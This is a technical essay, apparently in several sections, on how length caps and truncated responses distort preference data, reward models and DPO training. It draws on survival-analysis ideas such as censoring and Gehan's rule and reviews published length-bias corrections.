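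Nagpal also warns that Bradley–Terry models will probably misestimate preferences if the hazards of the underlying utilities aren't proportional, as might happen when a topic divides people. This concern is reasonable for a whole dataset, but a single pair can't violate the Bradley–Terry model, because any win probability between 0 and 1 corresponds to some difference in scores. A poor fit can show up only when the same scores must fit several pairs.

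### When dropping undecidable pairs is harmless

The identity leads to a useful result for a single pair. Suppose A and B have hazards a·h(t) and b·h(t), where a and b are constants. Their event times are independent of each other, and observation stops at times unrelated to either event. Let S_A(t) and S_B(t) be the probabilities that A and B have not had the event by time t, and let G(t) be the probability that both are still under observation. Then

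P(A is first and we see it) = a ∫ h(t) S_A(t) S_B(t) G(t) dt

P(B is first and we see it) = b ∫ h(t) S_A(t) S_B(t) G(t) dt.

For A to be first at time t, A must have the event then, B must not have had it yet, and both must be under observation. The two integrals are identical, so we can call both of them K. Among the pairs that Gehan's rule can decide, the share in which A is first is

aK / (aK + bK) = a / (a + b).

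Without censoring, G(t) is always 1. This makes K larger but leaves a/(a + b) unchanged. Dropping the undecidable pairs therefore reduces the amount of data without changing the win probability.

The proof holds even when one side is censored more often than the other and when G(t) falls to zero at a fixed limit. It needs no weights, which fits Cui and colleagues' finding that weighting made little difference when the treatment reduced the risk by a constant factor.

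In return, the analyst must assume that the ratio of hazards stays the same after observation stops. If the ratio varies, a and b become functions of time and cannot be moved outside their integrals. G(t) then affects the two integrals differently, and the share of wins depends on the length of follow-up, as in the surgery example.

The result also applies to each pair separately, not to an average over different kinds of pairs. In the concordance example, early deaths decided more of the easy pairs, which raised the average from 0.73 to 0.77 even though the hazards were proportional. A correctly specified Bradley–Terry model can avoid this problem because it estimates a score difference for each pair instead of one average win rate.

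### From running times to text

The result applies directly when a developer ranks programs by speed. Suppose the timeout is 60 seconds. If program A finishes in 20 seconds and program B is still running at the timeout, A is faster. If both time out, the developer can't tell which is faster and can drop the pair. If the hazards are proportional, the remaining pairs give the right scores.

Running times can easily violate that assumption. Suppose A usually takes one second but hangs for an hour in 20% of its runs, while B always takes 30 seconds. A wins every pair that has a winner when the timeout is ten seconds, but B wins 20% of all pairs when the timeout is a minute. A developer who used only the shorter timeout would see no sign of the problem except the number of undecidable pairs.

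The same method could rank responses by length, but not by quality, because the missing text can lower a response's quality as well as raise it. In the earlier coding example, we can use Gehan's rule to determine that the cut-off response B is longer than the finished response A, but not which is better. By this standard, no pair with a cut-off response can be ranked by quality, even if the other response is complete.

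The proof wouldn't justify a developer dropping all these pairs, because it relies on time determining both which patient wins and whether we see the result. With a length cap, the number of tokens determines whether the responses finish, but the verdict depends on their content. In the earlier example, the terse and wordy models each won half of the pairs in which both responses finished, but without a cap the terse model would have won only 42% of all pairs.

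Dropping these pairs may still do little harm to a reward model, because the model estimates the verdict from the two texts and a cap removes pairs according to their text alone. If raters judge a finished response the same way whatever the cap, the remaining pairs still show correctly how text affects the verdict, although they include no examples of longer responses. The same reasoning does not apply to a leaderboard that gives each language model a single score, because that score is an average that depends on which prompts remain.

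Another problem is that raters in most preference datasets choose a winner even when a response is cut off. In pair 4, the treated patient left after one year and the control patient died after three, so a statistician following Gehan's rule would declare no winner. A rater comparing a cut-off response with a finished one is more like a doctor who must judge which patient did better with only the first year of the treated patient's records. The doctor's opinion may well be informative, but it isn't an observation of who lived longer.

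Allison and Christakis note that if someone gives all the items the same rank, the likelihood for that person is 1, so the answer has no effect on the scores. An undecidable pair would also have no effect. But if a rater picks the finished response, the pair contributes σ(r(finished) − r(cut-off)), as if both responses had been complete. Training then raises the score of the finished response relative to the cut-off one, even if the rater would have chosen the cut-off one after reading its ending.

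## How the bias arises when chosen and rejected responses differ in length

When a rater compares a finished response with a longer one that was cut off, the rater underrates the longer response if the missing text would have improved it and overrates it if the missing text would have made it worse. These are errors only if the developer wants to know which response the rater would have preferred without a length cap, as the rest of this section assumes.

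### The error in the log-odds

Let V_A and V_B be the full quality of responses A and B, measured in Bradley–Terry score, so that the log-odds of A winning are V_A − V_B. As before, V(C) is the quality of the visible part, R is the remainder value, and V = V(C) + R. For a rater who judges only what is visible, the log-odds are

V_A(C) − V_B(C) = (V_A − V_B) − (R_A − R_B).

The first bracket is the answer the developer wants, and the second is the error. A finished response has R = 0.

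Suppose response A has 600 tokens and gains 0.4 points of score per 100 tokens, while response B has 300 tokens and gains 0.6 per 100. A cap of 400 tokens truncates A but not B, which lowers A's score from 2.4 to 1.6, below B's 1.8.

| Case | Score of A | Score of B | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in full | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0.646 |
| A stops at 400 tokens | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.450 |
| A stops at 400 tokens, and raters take off 0.5 for the missing ending | 1.1 | 1.8 | 0.332 |
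| Both in full, but A's last 200 tokens lose 0.5 per 100 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.231 |

In the second row, A has lost a remainder worth 0.8, which is enough to make it the likely loser instead of the likely winner. The third row adds a separate error, since raters may not only give a response no credit for the missing text but also mark it down for having no ending.

In the last row, A contradicts itself after token 400. Its first 400 tokens are the same as before, so raters who see only those would still give it a 45% chance, almost twice the correct figure. Deducting 0.5 for the missing ending would make their estimate more accurate in this case but less accurate in the first, and raters can't tell which case applies.

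If a cap stops both responses, the error is the difference between their remainders. Remainders of 0.8 and 0.6 give an error of 0.2, and equal remainders cancel. So the error is usually largest when the cap stops only one response. The exception is when one ending would have helped and the other would have hurt, as with remainders of 0.8 and −0.6, which give an error of 1.4.

The remainders may not cancel even when the responses are equally long. If B also had 600 tokens, at the same 0.6 per 100, it would lead by 1.2 in full and by 0.8 at the cap. Raters would then choose B in 69% of comparisons between the capped responses, instead of 77% between the full ones.

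The bias remains even if helpful and harmful endings balance out across a dataset. Suppose the visible part of A leads by one point, and its ending is equally likely to add two points or subtract two. Raters who see only the fragment choose A 73% of the time. Raters who see the whole response choose it 95% of the time after a good ending and 27% after a bad one, which averages 61%. Ratings of the fragment therefore overstate how often raters would prefer the full response, even though the endings add zero points on average.

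### Raters who guess the ending

The calculation so far assumes that raters ignore whatever they can't see, or subtract a fixed amount for it. They might instead guess how the response would have continued.

Researchers who train robots and game-playing agents meet this problem often, because they usually ask people to compare short segments of behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, used a task in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching a goal. The most common model of such judgments, *partial return*, adds up the points within the segment. Another, *change in expected return*, also counts how good a position the vehicle is in at the end:

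points in the segment + value of the final position − value of the starting position.

A vehicle that picks up two coins while driving away from the goal may have a higher partial return than one that drives straight towards the goal but hasn't reached it, but the second vehicle does better on change in expected return.

For two responses to the same prompt, the starting values cancel. If a rater adds a guess about each response's missing remainder to its visible quality, the error is the difference between the real remainders and the guessed ones. If the rater expects A to gain 0.4 in quality per 100 tokens for another 200 tokens, A's estimated chance of winning is 0.646, which is correct if the ending is good. But if A is about to contradict itself, the true chance is 0.231, and the rater would have been more accurate ignoring the missing text.

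Some evidence suggests that people do look ahead. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes *regret* as a better model of human preferences than partial return. Regret measures how far each decision falls short of the best available one. When actions have predictable results, as adding a token to a text does, regret gives the same ranking as change in expected return. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) shows that regret and partial return also give the same ranking if both segments start in the same place and run to a natural end. Whether raters look ahead therefore matters only when at least one segment is cut off.

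Both regret and change in expected return assume that the best possible continuation follows. A language model may not write that continuation, so raters who judge by either measure would tend to overrate fragments rather than mark them down for having no ending. Nobody seems to have measured which tendency is stronger for text.

A developer may be able to influence the choice. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people to follow one model or the other, and the participants' judgments came to match that model closely. Changing only the wording of the question had a weaker effect that was significant only in some settings. In a follow-up experiment, people had to apply their training to a new task, and for one of the models their judgments did not conform to it at all, possibly because the training tired them out. It is therefore uncertain whether similar training would work for raters who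 judge responses on many different topics.

### When the cut comes after the verdict

Training software can also shorten a response that the rater read in full, which leaves a correct verdict attached to incomplete text.

Statisticians call this a *censored covariate* because the incomplete value is an input to the model rather than the outcome it predicts. Ashner and Garcia (2023), in *Exploring the validity of the complete case analysis for regression models*, give an example from Huntington's disease, where a researcher wants to predict the severity of a patient's symptoms from the time of diagnosis. The researcher knows every patient's current symptoms, but for patients without a diagnosis knows only that it will come after their last visit. In preference data, the verdict corresponds to the symptoms and the two texts to the time of diagnosis.

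The direction of the error depends on whether the text is cut before or after rating. Raters who see only a fragment can't count the value of the missing text, but when software cuts the text after rating, the label still includes that value, and training attributes it to the text that remains. In the example, the label reflects A's full 2.4 points, so a reward model trained on only the first 400 tokens learns to give them 2.4 points instead of 1.6. If A later contradicted itself and its full value fell to 0.6, the model would learn to give the same 400 tokens 0.6.

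These scores are reasonable forecasts of how the full response will turn out, but they are wrong for a finished response of 400 tokens. If the software has put an end token at the cut, a reward model can't easily tell a truncated response from a finished one.

Ashner and Garcia mainly study when an analyst can safely drop incomplete cases. Censored covariates are missing not at random, so many textbook methods don't apply, but dropping the incomplete cases can still be valid. It is valid if, among cases with the same true inputs, the random part of the outcome averages zero whether or not the case is censored. They collected five versions of this assumption from the literature, showed that each stronger version implies the weaker ones, and proved that the weakest is enough for the estimates to approach the true values as the data grow.

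A fixed token limit applied after rating satisfies the strongest version of the independence assumption, because a constant does not depend on the texts or the verdict. If the limit also covers the prompt, the number of tokens left for the response depends on the prompt's length. The developer knows that length, so a slightly weaker version of the assumption holds. A reward model can therefore learn correctly from the pairs that remain after a developer deletes the overlong ones.

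Keeping the shortened text as if it were complete has no such justification. Ashner and Garcia warn that standard software correctly drops incomplete cases only if the analyst marks the value as missing, instead of entering the point where observation stopped. TRL's DPO trainer keeps the shortened text by default, which is equivalent to entering the stopping point.

Dropping pairs is unsafe if the decision to drop a pair depends on which response was preferred. In the Huntington's example, this happens if the outcome is motor impairment and patients leave the study because they can no longer move well enough to take part. A developer could make the same mistake by checking only whether the *chosen* response fits within the length limit. Suppose each of 100 pairs has one response that exceeds the limit and one that fits, and the long response is preferred in 60 of them. The filter deletes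 those 60 pairs and keeps the other 40, so the long response loses every remaining comparison.

### What leaves the DPO sum

In DPO, the score of a response with T tokens of text is a sum with one term for each token and one for the end token:

β · [ Σ log(π(yₜ) / π_ref(yₜ)) + log(π(end) / π_ref(end)) ], with t running from 1 to T.

If the software keeps only the first k tokens, it drops the terms from k + 1 to T and the term for the end token. With a limit of 400 response tokens, A loses 200 text terms and its end-token term, while B keeps all its terms.

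Because the last 200 tokens of A are missing, training doesn't directly reinforce them if A was chosen or discourage them if A was rejected.

Truncation can also affect when the model learns to stop. Suppose A was chosen. Training on the full pair would make the model more likely to stop where A stopped and less likely to stop where B stopped. Truncating A removes the first effect, so the model may learn to stop less readily in general and write longer responses. If A was rejected, the remaining effect encourages the model to stop where B did. This follows from the formula, but the size of the effect in practice is unknown and may be small, since the stop token is only one among hundreds.

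Truncating a response also changes how strongly training updates the remaining tokens. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has already raised the log-probability of each of the 600 tokens in the chosen response, A, by 0.01 and lowered that of each of the 300 tokens in the rejected response, B, by the same amount. Ignoring end tokens, A's score is 0.6 and B's is −0.3, so A leads by 0.9. Removing A's last 200 tokens reduces the lead to 0.7. Each update is proportional to 1 − σ(lead), which rises from 0.289 to 0.332, so the remaining tokens get updates about 15% larger.

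*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO is especially sensitive to pairs with large differences in length, because a response's probability is a product over all its tokens. Truncating the longer response narrows the gap in length. Shorter limits might therefore improve a model for reasons unrelated to the quality of the missing text.

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, derive what a correct comparison of shortened responses would need. In their version of the Bradley–Terry model, the score of the first k tokens is

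(sum of token rewards up to k) + V*(state after token k),

where V* is the value of continuing in the best way from that point. They prove that DPO would reach the same optimal policy with this formula as with full responses. The V* term does the job of the remainder value in the error formula above, with the difference that V* assumes the best continuation and R belongs to the text the model actually wrote.

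Nobody can compute V* exactly for a real language model, so Xiao and colleagues leave it out and reuse the preference label from the full responses. This is harmless if V* is nearly equal for the two responses at the point where they are cut. Their experiments on shortening responses, like those in *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025), test how often the ranking stays the same. Xiao and colleagues warn that the method may not suit tasks such as mathematics, where the decisive part comes at the end.

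### Length bias is a separate problem

Length bias is the tendency of raters or reward models to give longer responses more credit than their content merits. It differs from the censoring error, which comes from text that nobody read or that the trainer discarded.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) tests for length bias with mathematics questions, because a correct answer can be short or long. For each question, the test includes a concise correct answer, a verbose correct answer and an incorrect one. A reward model passes if verbosity alone doesn't make it prefer the incorrect answer. The scores of a model that passes may still depend on length for other reasons.

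Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, found a strong length bias in reward models trained on the OpenAssistant dataset. They tested the models with the real prompts, then with each prompt replaced by the words "empty prompt" or by a random prompt from another pair. One Llama model picked the preferred response 56.3% of the time with the real prompts, 60.1% with the empty ones and 61.4% with the random ones. The preferred response was longer in 59.8% of the test pairs, so a model could get nearly the same result by always picking the longer response.

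Length bias and the censoring error can partly cancel each other. Suppose raters add an undeserved 0.1 points for every 100 tokens they see. If they read A and B in full, A's lead grows from 0.6 to 0.9, and its chance of winning rises from 0.646 to 0.711. If a cap stops A at 400 tokens, A is only 100 visible tokens longer than B, so length bias adds just 0.1. A's chance of winning is then 0.475, compared with 0.450 without length bias.

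Removing the length bias perfectly returns the verdict to 0.450, which is further from the true 0.646 than before. When A's ending is harmful and the true figure is 0.231, the same correction helps only slightly. A method that works well against length bias may therefore do little for cut-off responses or make their scores worse. None of the methods below was designed for cut-off responses, and the judgments about how they would affect the censoring error are inferred from how they work.

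### Comparing a response with itself

Cai and colleagues correct for length bias with the response-conditioned Bradley–Terry model, which adds training pairs that keep the response the same and change the prompt. For a chosen response of 300 words, for example, they add a limit to the prompt that the response breaks, such as "answer in 200 words or less". They then train the reward model to score the response higher with the original prompt than with the new one. For a rejected response, they add a limit that the response meets and train the model to score it higher with the new prompt. They want the model to treat length as something the user can ask for instead of a general sign of quality.

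For the test, GPT-4o rewrote each pair twice, once making the rejected response longer than the chosen one and once making it shorter. Accuracy on these pairs rose from 55.6% to 72.4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 59.1% to 69.6% for a small Qwen model. ODIN, an earlier method that separates the reward model's score into a length part and a quality part, reached 60.9% and 56.1%, respectively. In DPO training, the new method raised the Llama model's win rate against its starting version from 42.5% to 64.3%, with responses about a sixth shorter.

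The added pairs avoid most of the censoring error because both sides contain the same fragment with the same remainder, and the remainders cancel. But the reward model also trains on the original pairs, which still have raters' verdicts on cut-off text, so the method would leave those errors in place.

Adding length limits to the prompts could also introduce a few errors. If a cap stops a 600-token response at 400 tokens, the fragment meets a limit of 500 tokens that the full response would have broken. The training data would then reward the response for following the limit only because it was cut off. A developer who knows which responses hit the cap can avoid this by giving them only limits below the cap, which they have already exceeded.

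### Rewriting responses at a different length

In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) change the responses instead of the prompts. They took 50,000 pairs in which the preferred response was clearly longer, then used GPT-4o-mini to write about 945,000 variants. Some variants keep the content but change the length, for example by removing repetition. Others keep the length but make the content worse, for example by removing details.

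They then scored the original pairs with a reference model. They classed a pair as length-biased if the model initially ranked the longer response higher but usually reversed the ranking when a rewrite altered the length. This happened in 23,651 of 49,861 pairs, or 47.4%. The figure comes from one small model and from pairs selected because the longer response had won, so it doesn't estimate how common length bias is among human raters.

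For each biased pair, the reward model was trained to prefer the shorter response over a shortened version of the longer one. On human-judged pairs where the preferred response was much shorter, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%. The model no longer strongly favored the wrong response on these pairs, but it did no better than chance. The results were more impressive for a language model trained with the new reward model. Its length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers, rose from 19.0% to 37.2%, while its answers became 45% shorter.

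This method would probably hide the censoring error. It assumes that a preference between two responses of about the same length reflects their content. A finished 400-token response and a 400-token fragment have the same length, but the fragment lacks an ending.

Rewriting a truncated response makes the truncation harder to detect. If GPT-4o-mini condenses A's 400 visible tokens to 300, the result may read like a finished answer. Its content is worth 1.6 points against B's 1.8, so the new training pair ranks B higher. This ranking is correct for the fragment but wrong for the full response. The dataset would then contain two errors about A, and checking for a missing end token would not reveal the second.

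### Deciding how much length should count

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, object to subtracting the effect of length from every score because people want longer answers to some questions. In their method, ALBM, the reward model scores quality and length separately, and a third component sets the weight of the length score based on the prompt.

They used the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses to split their test data by whether length seemed to affect the verdict. "Balanced data" in the table refers to an earlier method that evens out lengths in the training set.

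| Method | Overall accuracy | Failures where length matters | Failures where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% |

The two older methods made fewer mistakes where length was irrelevant but lost more accuracy where it mattered. ALBM's overall gain over the standard model is only one percentage point. The split is also somewhat circular, because it uses the lengths of the winning and losing responses to define whether length mattered.

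Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, question the assumption that each extra token adds the same amount of undeserved score. They trained a small network to predict a reward model's score from length alone. The score rose steeply among short responses, levelled off among long ones and sometimes fell slightly. A constant deduction per token would therefore penalize long responses too much, and these are also the most likely to have hit a length cap and already lost some of their value.

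Their correction lowered accuracy on pairs where the chosen response was longer, raised it where the rejected one was longer, and slightly reduced it overall. They interpret the losses as the removal of a shortcut, since ranking by length alone would be 100% accurate on pairs where the chosen response is longer. This is plausible, but the results would look much the same if the correction had removed some of the legitimate value of length that Bu and colleagues describe.

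Flexible methods like these can learn the censoring error as if it were a preference. Suppose coding prompts need long answers, a length cap cuts off many of those answers, and raters prefer a short program that runs to a long one that was cut off and doesn't. ALBM's prompt component would learn that users asking for code prefer shorter answers, although ratings of uncapped answers might have shown that they prefer longer ones.

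### Dividing by length

SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model, uses the average log-probability per token as its score:

(β / |y|) · log π(y), where |y| is the number of tokens in the response.

SimPO divides by length, which stops a response from scoring higher or lower just because its sum has more terms. But if raters chose B because A was incomplete, SimPO still trains on that choice. If the software cut A after the raters chose, SimPO averages over the 400 remaining tokens, and the average doesn't indicate that 200 are missing.

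*REFA* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024) argues that length normalisation can also teach a model to stop too early. A language model tends to become more certain of each next token as a response goes on, because it has more context. On UltraFeedback responses, average uncertainty per token fell with length for both Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. A short response therefore tends to have a lower average log-probability than a long one.

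Training with a normalised loss pushes down the average log-probability of rejected responses. The model can achieve this by learning what is wrong with them, or by shifting probability towards versions that end early, which already have lower averages. Gupta and colleagues call the second method the URSLA shortcut, after their conjecture about uncertainty and length. The responses in the dataset don't change, so the shortcut has to work through the probability of the end token.

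There is better evidence that uncertainty falls than that models take the shortcut. Gupta and colleagues describe SimPO's responses as potentially terse, but in Xiao and colleagues' experiments they were longer on average than DPO's, at 1,777 against 1,569 for Mistral and 1,777 against 1,644 for Llama. These averages don't suggest that SimPO's responses generally stop early, though some individual answers could still stop too soon.

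REFA counters the shortcut with a penalty on the end token:

λ · P(end token at |y|) · max(0, target length − |y|).

The target is the length of the longest response to the same prompt, so the penalty is greater for responses that end well before it. Average response length rose as λ increased. After three rounds of training, a Llama-3-8B model reached a length-controlled win rate of 52.2% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, compared with 38.8% for SPPO, a rival method. REFA also learns from several responses per prompt and uses a different loss from SimPO's, so its result cannot be attributed to the end-token penalty alone.

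Cut-off responses could make this penalty counterproductive. Suppose one response to a prompt finishes at 300 tokens and another gets stuck in a loop until a cap stops it at 512. The target length becomes 512 tokens, so the finished response gets a penalty proportional to its 212-token shortfall, while the looping response gets none. Training would discourage the model from finishing, and more of its future responses would hit the cap. Excluding cut-off responses when setting the target would avoid this.

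Another version of the REFA penalty discourages the end token before a response reaches a set token budget and encourages it afterwards. With a budget of 256 tokens, average length moved towards 256 as the penalty increased, although quality fell when the penalty was too strong. A budget well below the cap could reduce the number of cut-off responses in later rounds of data collection, but it would not change the verdicts already in the dataset.

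### Removing one bias and strengthening another

The simplest way to discourage long-winded responses is to subtract reward for length during reinforcement learning. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tried this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using penalties of zero, four or eight points per 100 tokens and four random seeds for each. The penalty shortened responses, but it also made the model express more confidence and answer fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause these changes.

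A reward model may overvalue several features that tend to occur together, such as length and a confident tone. If a developer penalizes length, training can still raise the reward by making responses sound more confident. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*.

They prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of test responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or overcorrects, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. The difference appears only in the responses a model produces after training on the corrected reward. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found none that reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias. They recommend testing each correction on at least two different models, and tracking length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness.

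A length penalty could similarly hide the censoring problem without fixing it. Fewer responses would reach the cap as they got shorter, but the reward model would still have the scores it learned from fragments. A fixed test set with the same cap as the training data wouldn't reveal the error either, because its labels are wrong in the same direction. In the example, a reward model that scores B above A would match the preferences of 55% of the raters who saw A stop at 400 tokens, but only 35% of those who read all of it.

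## How well the opening of a response predicts the verdict on the whole

The error from a length cap is the difference between the two missing remainders, so a cap does little harm if the visible text shows which response is better. When a user asks how to break into a bank account, a rater can usually tell a refusal from a set of instructions within a sentence. Experiments on shortened responses suggest that openings contain much of the information behind verdicts on chat responses. But most of these experiments don't shorten responses the way a length cap does, and openings that are informative on average can still mislead in a particular pair.

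### Training on the first half of every response

*Shallow Preference Signals* kept only the first 50%, 40%, 33% or 25% of the tokens in every response and left the verdicts unchanged. The researchers trained reward models on the shortened pairs, starting from Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, and tested them on RewardBench, where a reward model has to give the better of two responses the higher score. Language models wrote the responses in the Skywork, UltraFeedback and RLHFlow datasets, and people wrote those in SHP.

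| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 0.7585 | 0.7588 | 0.7635 | 0.7000 | 0.6992 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.7391 | 0.7327 | 0.7194 | 0.7018 | 0.6355 |
| RLHFlow | 0.6596 | 0.7216 | 0.6971 | 0.6244 | 0.5562 |
| SHP | 0.7008 | 0.7056 | 0.6989 | 0.6882 | 0.6712 |

Cutting the responses to half their length barely changed the totals for Skywork and SHP, slightly lowered UltraFeedback's and raised RLHFlow's by six points. Cutting them to a quarter lowered all four totals compared with full responses, by three points for SHP and about ten for UltraFeedback and RLHFlow. People wrote the SHP responses, so its result makes it less likely that the pattern comes only from the way language models generate each token from the ones before.

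The totals combine large changes in opposite directions. With Skywork data cut to 50%, accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 0.8073 to 0.7318, while accuracy on reasoning rose from 0.7043 to 0.7769. RLHFlow's improvement came almost entirely from reasoning, which rose from 0.5984 to 0.8374 while chat and safety both fell slightly. It would be odd if the second half of a response made correct reasoning harder to recognise. Some of these changes may be noise, since Skywork's reasoning score rose to 0.8101 at 40%, fell to 0.7064 at 33% and rose again to 0.7450 at 25%. The results have no error bars, so Skywork's overall gain of 0.0003 at 50% is best read as little or no change.

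The researchers also used the Skywork pairs to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 21.45% before training. Training on full responses raised it to 24.90%, on the first half of each response to 25.19%, and on the first 40% of each response to 24.85%. Training on the first third raised it to only 23.51%, and training on the first quarter lowered it slightly, to 21.13%.

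In another experiment, a DPO-trained Llama model differed from its reference model mainly in the probabilities it gave to early tokens. *Shallow Preference Signals* presents this as more evidence that the difference in quality lies in the opening. The result may instead show that DPO learns mostly from openings, or that both models continue a good start in much the same way.

None of this tests a fixed length cap, because each response lost the same fraction of its text. Halving a 600-token response and a 300-token one leaves 300 and 150 tokens, so the longer one is still twice as long, and neither has an ending. A 400-token cap leaves 400 and 300, so the longer response loses a third of its text, including its ending, while the shorter one loses nothing. A reward model could learn quite different things from the lengths or the missing endings in the two cases.

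The verdicts also came from raters who had read the full responses, so the experiments resemble the case where training software cuts the text after rating. They show that a model can learn from openings with correct labels, but not that raters who saw only the openings would have given the same verdicts.

The researchers warn that training on truncated data "only improves the performance on metrics" and may take a model further from what people value. They think existing methods already concentrate too much on the first few tokens. If so, a benchmark that mostly rewards good openings would not show what the model failed to learn about the rest of a response.

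### Cutting only the longer response

Xiao and colleagues' method is closer to a length cap, because it cuts only the longer response in each pair, down to the length of the shorter one. To check whether the ranking held, they had a model write a new ending for the shortened response, and a reward model compared the completed response with the uncut one. The original winner still won in 91.4% of UltraFeedback pairs, and in 93.8% and 98.5% of pairs in two datasets of responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. This check measures whether the opening can still lead to a good response, not whether the fragment would win without an ending.

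Judging only the openings could introduce a serious bias even if 91% of verdicts stayed the same. Suppose the longer response should win 55 of 100 pairs, and judging the openings reverses nine verdicts. If the reversals affect long and short winners in proportion, the longer response still wins about 54 pairs. If all nine are pairs that the longer response should have won, it wins only 46, and the data seem to favour shorter responses.

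Xiao and colleagues also compared their method with one that cuts both responses by the same fraction. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for a Mistral 7B model.

| Training text | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| Full responses | 12.9% | 20.0% |
| First half of each response | 17.2% | 17.0% |
| Longer response cut to match the shorter | 24.7% | 24.2% |

The two kinds of cut clearly have different effects, so results from cutting both responses to equal fractions may not hold when only one response is cut. Matching the lengths may have helped for reasons unrelated to the missing text, because DPO is sensitive to differences in length. All three rows also use verdicts on full responses.

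Among three other datasets, the method lowered the win rate by 2.8 points in the one where 93.8% of rankings stayed the same, and raised it by 2.0 and 2.9 points in the two where 98.5% and 98.9% stayed the same. This suggests even a modest number of reversals can matter. But the UltraFeedback pairs had the lowest share of unchanged rankings, 91.4%, and still showed a gain of nearly 12 points in the DPO column. Xiao and colleagues point out that the model writing the new endings for UltraFeedback behaved differently from the models that wrote the original responses, so 91.4% may be too low.

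### Scoring an unfinished response

Developers sometimes use a reward model to score a response before it is finished. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that starts many responses to the same prompt and abandons those that score low along the way. In one of the paper's examples, a refusal to help with stealing from a bank account scored 2.92 partway through and 8.19 at the end. A response that started to explain how hackers work scored −1.88 partway through and −0.50 at the end.

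Sun and colleagues also scored 1,000 responses to a single prompt after 256 tokens and found a substantial correlation with the final scores. Abandoning every response that was behind the eventual winner at that point would have saved about 85% of the tokens, although in practice the winner isn't known in advance. They caution that a response can continue in an unexpected way. *TreeBoN* (2024) gives a more pessimistic account and calls partial scores "chaotic". In its examples, scores went up and down from one sentence to the next, so a response with a low partial score could still finish with a high one.

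Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model trained on pairs of complete responses can fit every pair perfectly and still give any score to the openings of those responses.

An example with two-token responses shows why. A user asks whether a mushroom is safe to eat. The better response is "Not safe", and the worse one is "Quite safe". Suppose training gives them scores of 2 and 0. We can write each score as a sum of token contributions, so the contributions of "Not" and the "safe" after it must add up to 2. They could be 0 and 2, 1.5 and 0.5, or −3 and 5. The training data contain no response consisting only of "Not", so the loss is the same however the 2 points are divided between the tokens.

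| Possible reward model | "Not" | "Not safe" | "Quite" | "Quite safe" | Predicted chance that "Not" beats "Quite" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Model 2 | 1.5 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 92% |
| Model 3 | −3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0.1% |

The general proof also counts equations and unknowns. Training fixes one total for each response, but each token has its own unknown contribution, so infinitely many combinations of contributions fit that total.

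A real reward model is more constrained than this because a single network scores every text. It will probably score the first 200 tokens of a long answer much like a complete 200-token answer with similar content. Its scores for fragments may therefore be sensible in practice, even though the theorem shows that the training loss doesn't guarantee this.

DPO is a partial exception. A language model's probability for an opening is the total probability of all responses that begin with it, so a model with the right probabilities for complete responses also has the right ones for openings. This may help explain why, in *Shallow Preference Signals*, the DPO scores of truncated responses agreed well with the verdicts on the full responses.

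Ordinary reward models do worse on openings than on complete responses. Rashid and colleagues took 40 pairs of summaries, cut most of them short, and asked two annotators which summary in each pair looked more promising. A reward model trained on complete summaries agreed with the annotators 80% of the time when the summaries were whole, but only 50%, 43% and 50% of the time when 25%, 50% and 75% of the text remained. These figures are very rough because there were only about ten pairs at each length.

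Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *From Outcomes to Processes*, using HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations that people judged for helpfulness and harmlessness. Reward models trained on complete responses gave the eventual winner the higher score in only 57% of pairs from the first five tokens and 60% from the first 50. Flaws in the reward models don't fully explain these results, because GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, used in place of human raters, also agreed with the final verdicts in fewer than 65% of pairs after 50 tokens.

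These low figures are compatible with good results from training on half-responses. Fifty tokens may be much less than half a response, and a reward model can learn from weak evidence. If openings predict the right winner in 60% of pairs, a model trained on tens of thousands of pairs can learn which kinds of opening tend to win. The opening would still be a poor substitute for the whole response when judging any one pair.

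### Teaching a reward model to judge openings

One remedy for arbitrary scores is to train on openings as well. Rashid and colleagues cut both responses at the same token and label the pair of openings with the verdict on the full responses. They prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the first opening's score minus the second's equals the log-odds that a response starting with the first beats one starting with the second.

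In one experiment, the new reward model guided a language model's choice of each token, and a separate reward model scored the finished text. Reddit summaries averaged 2.36, compared with 1.57 when a reward model trained only on complete responses guided the choices. On UltraFeedback, the average was 0.21, compared with 0.01. On HH-RLHF, the difference was small and not statistically significant.

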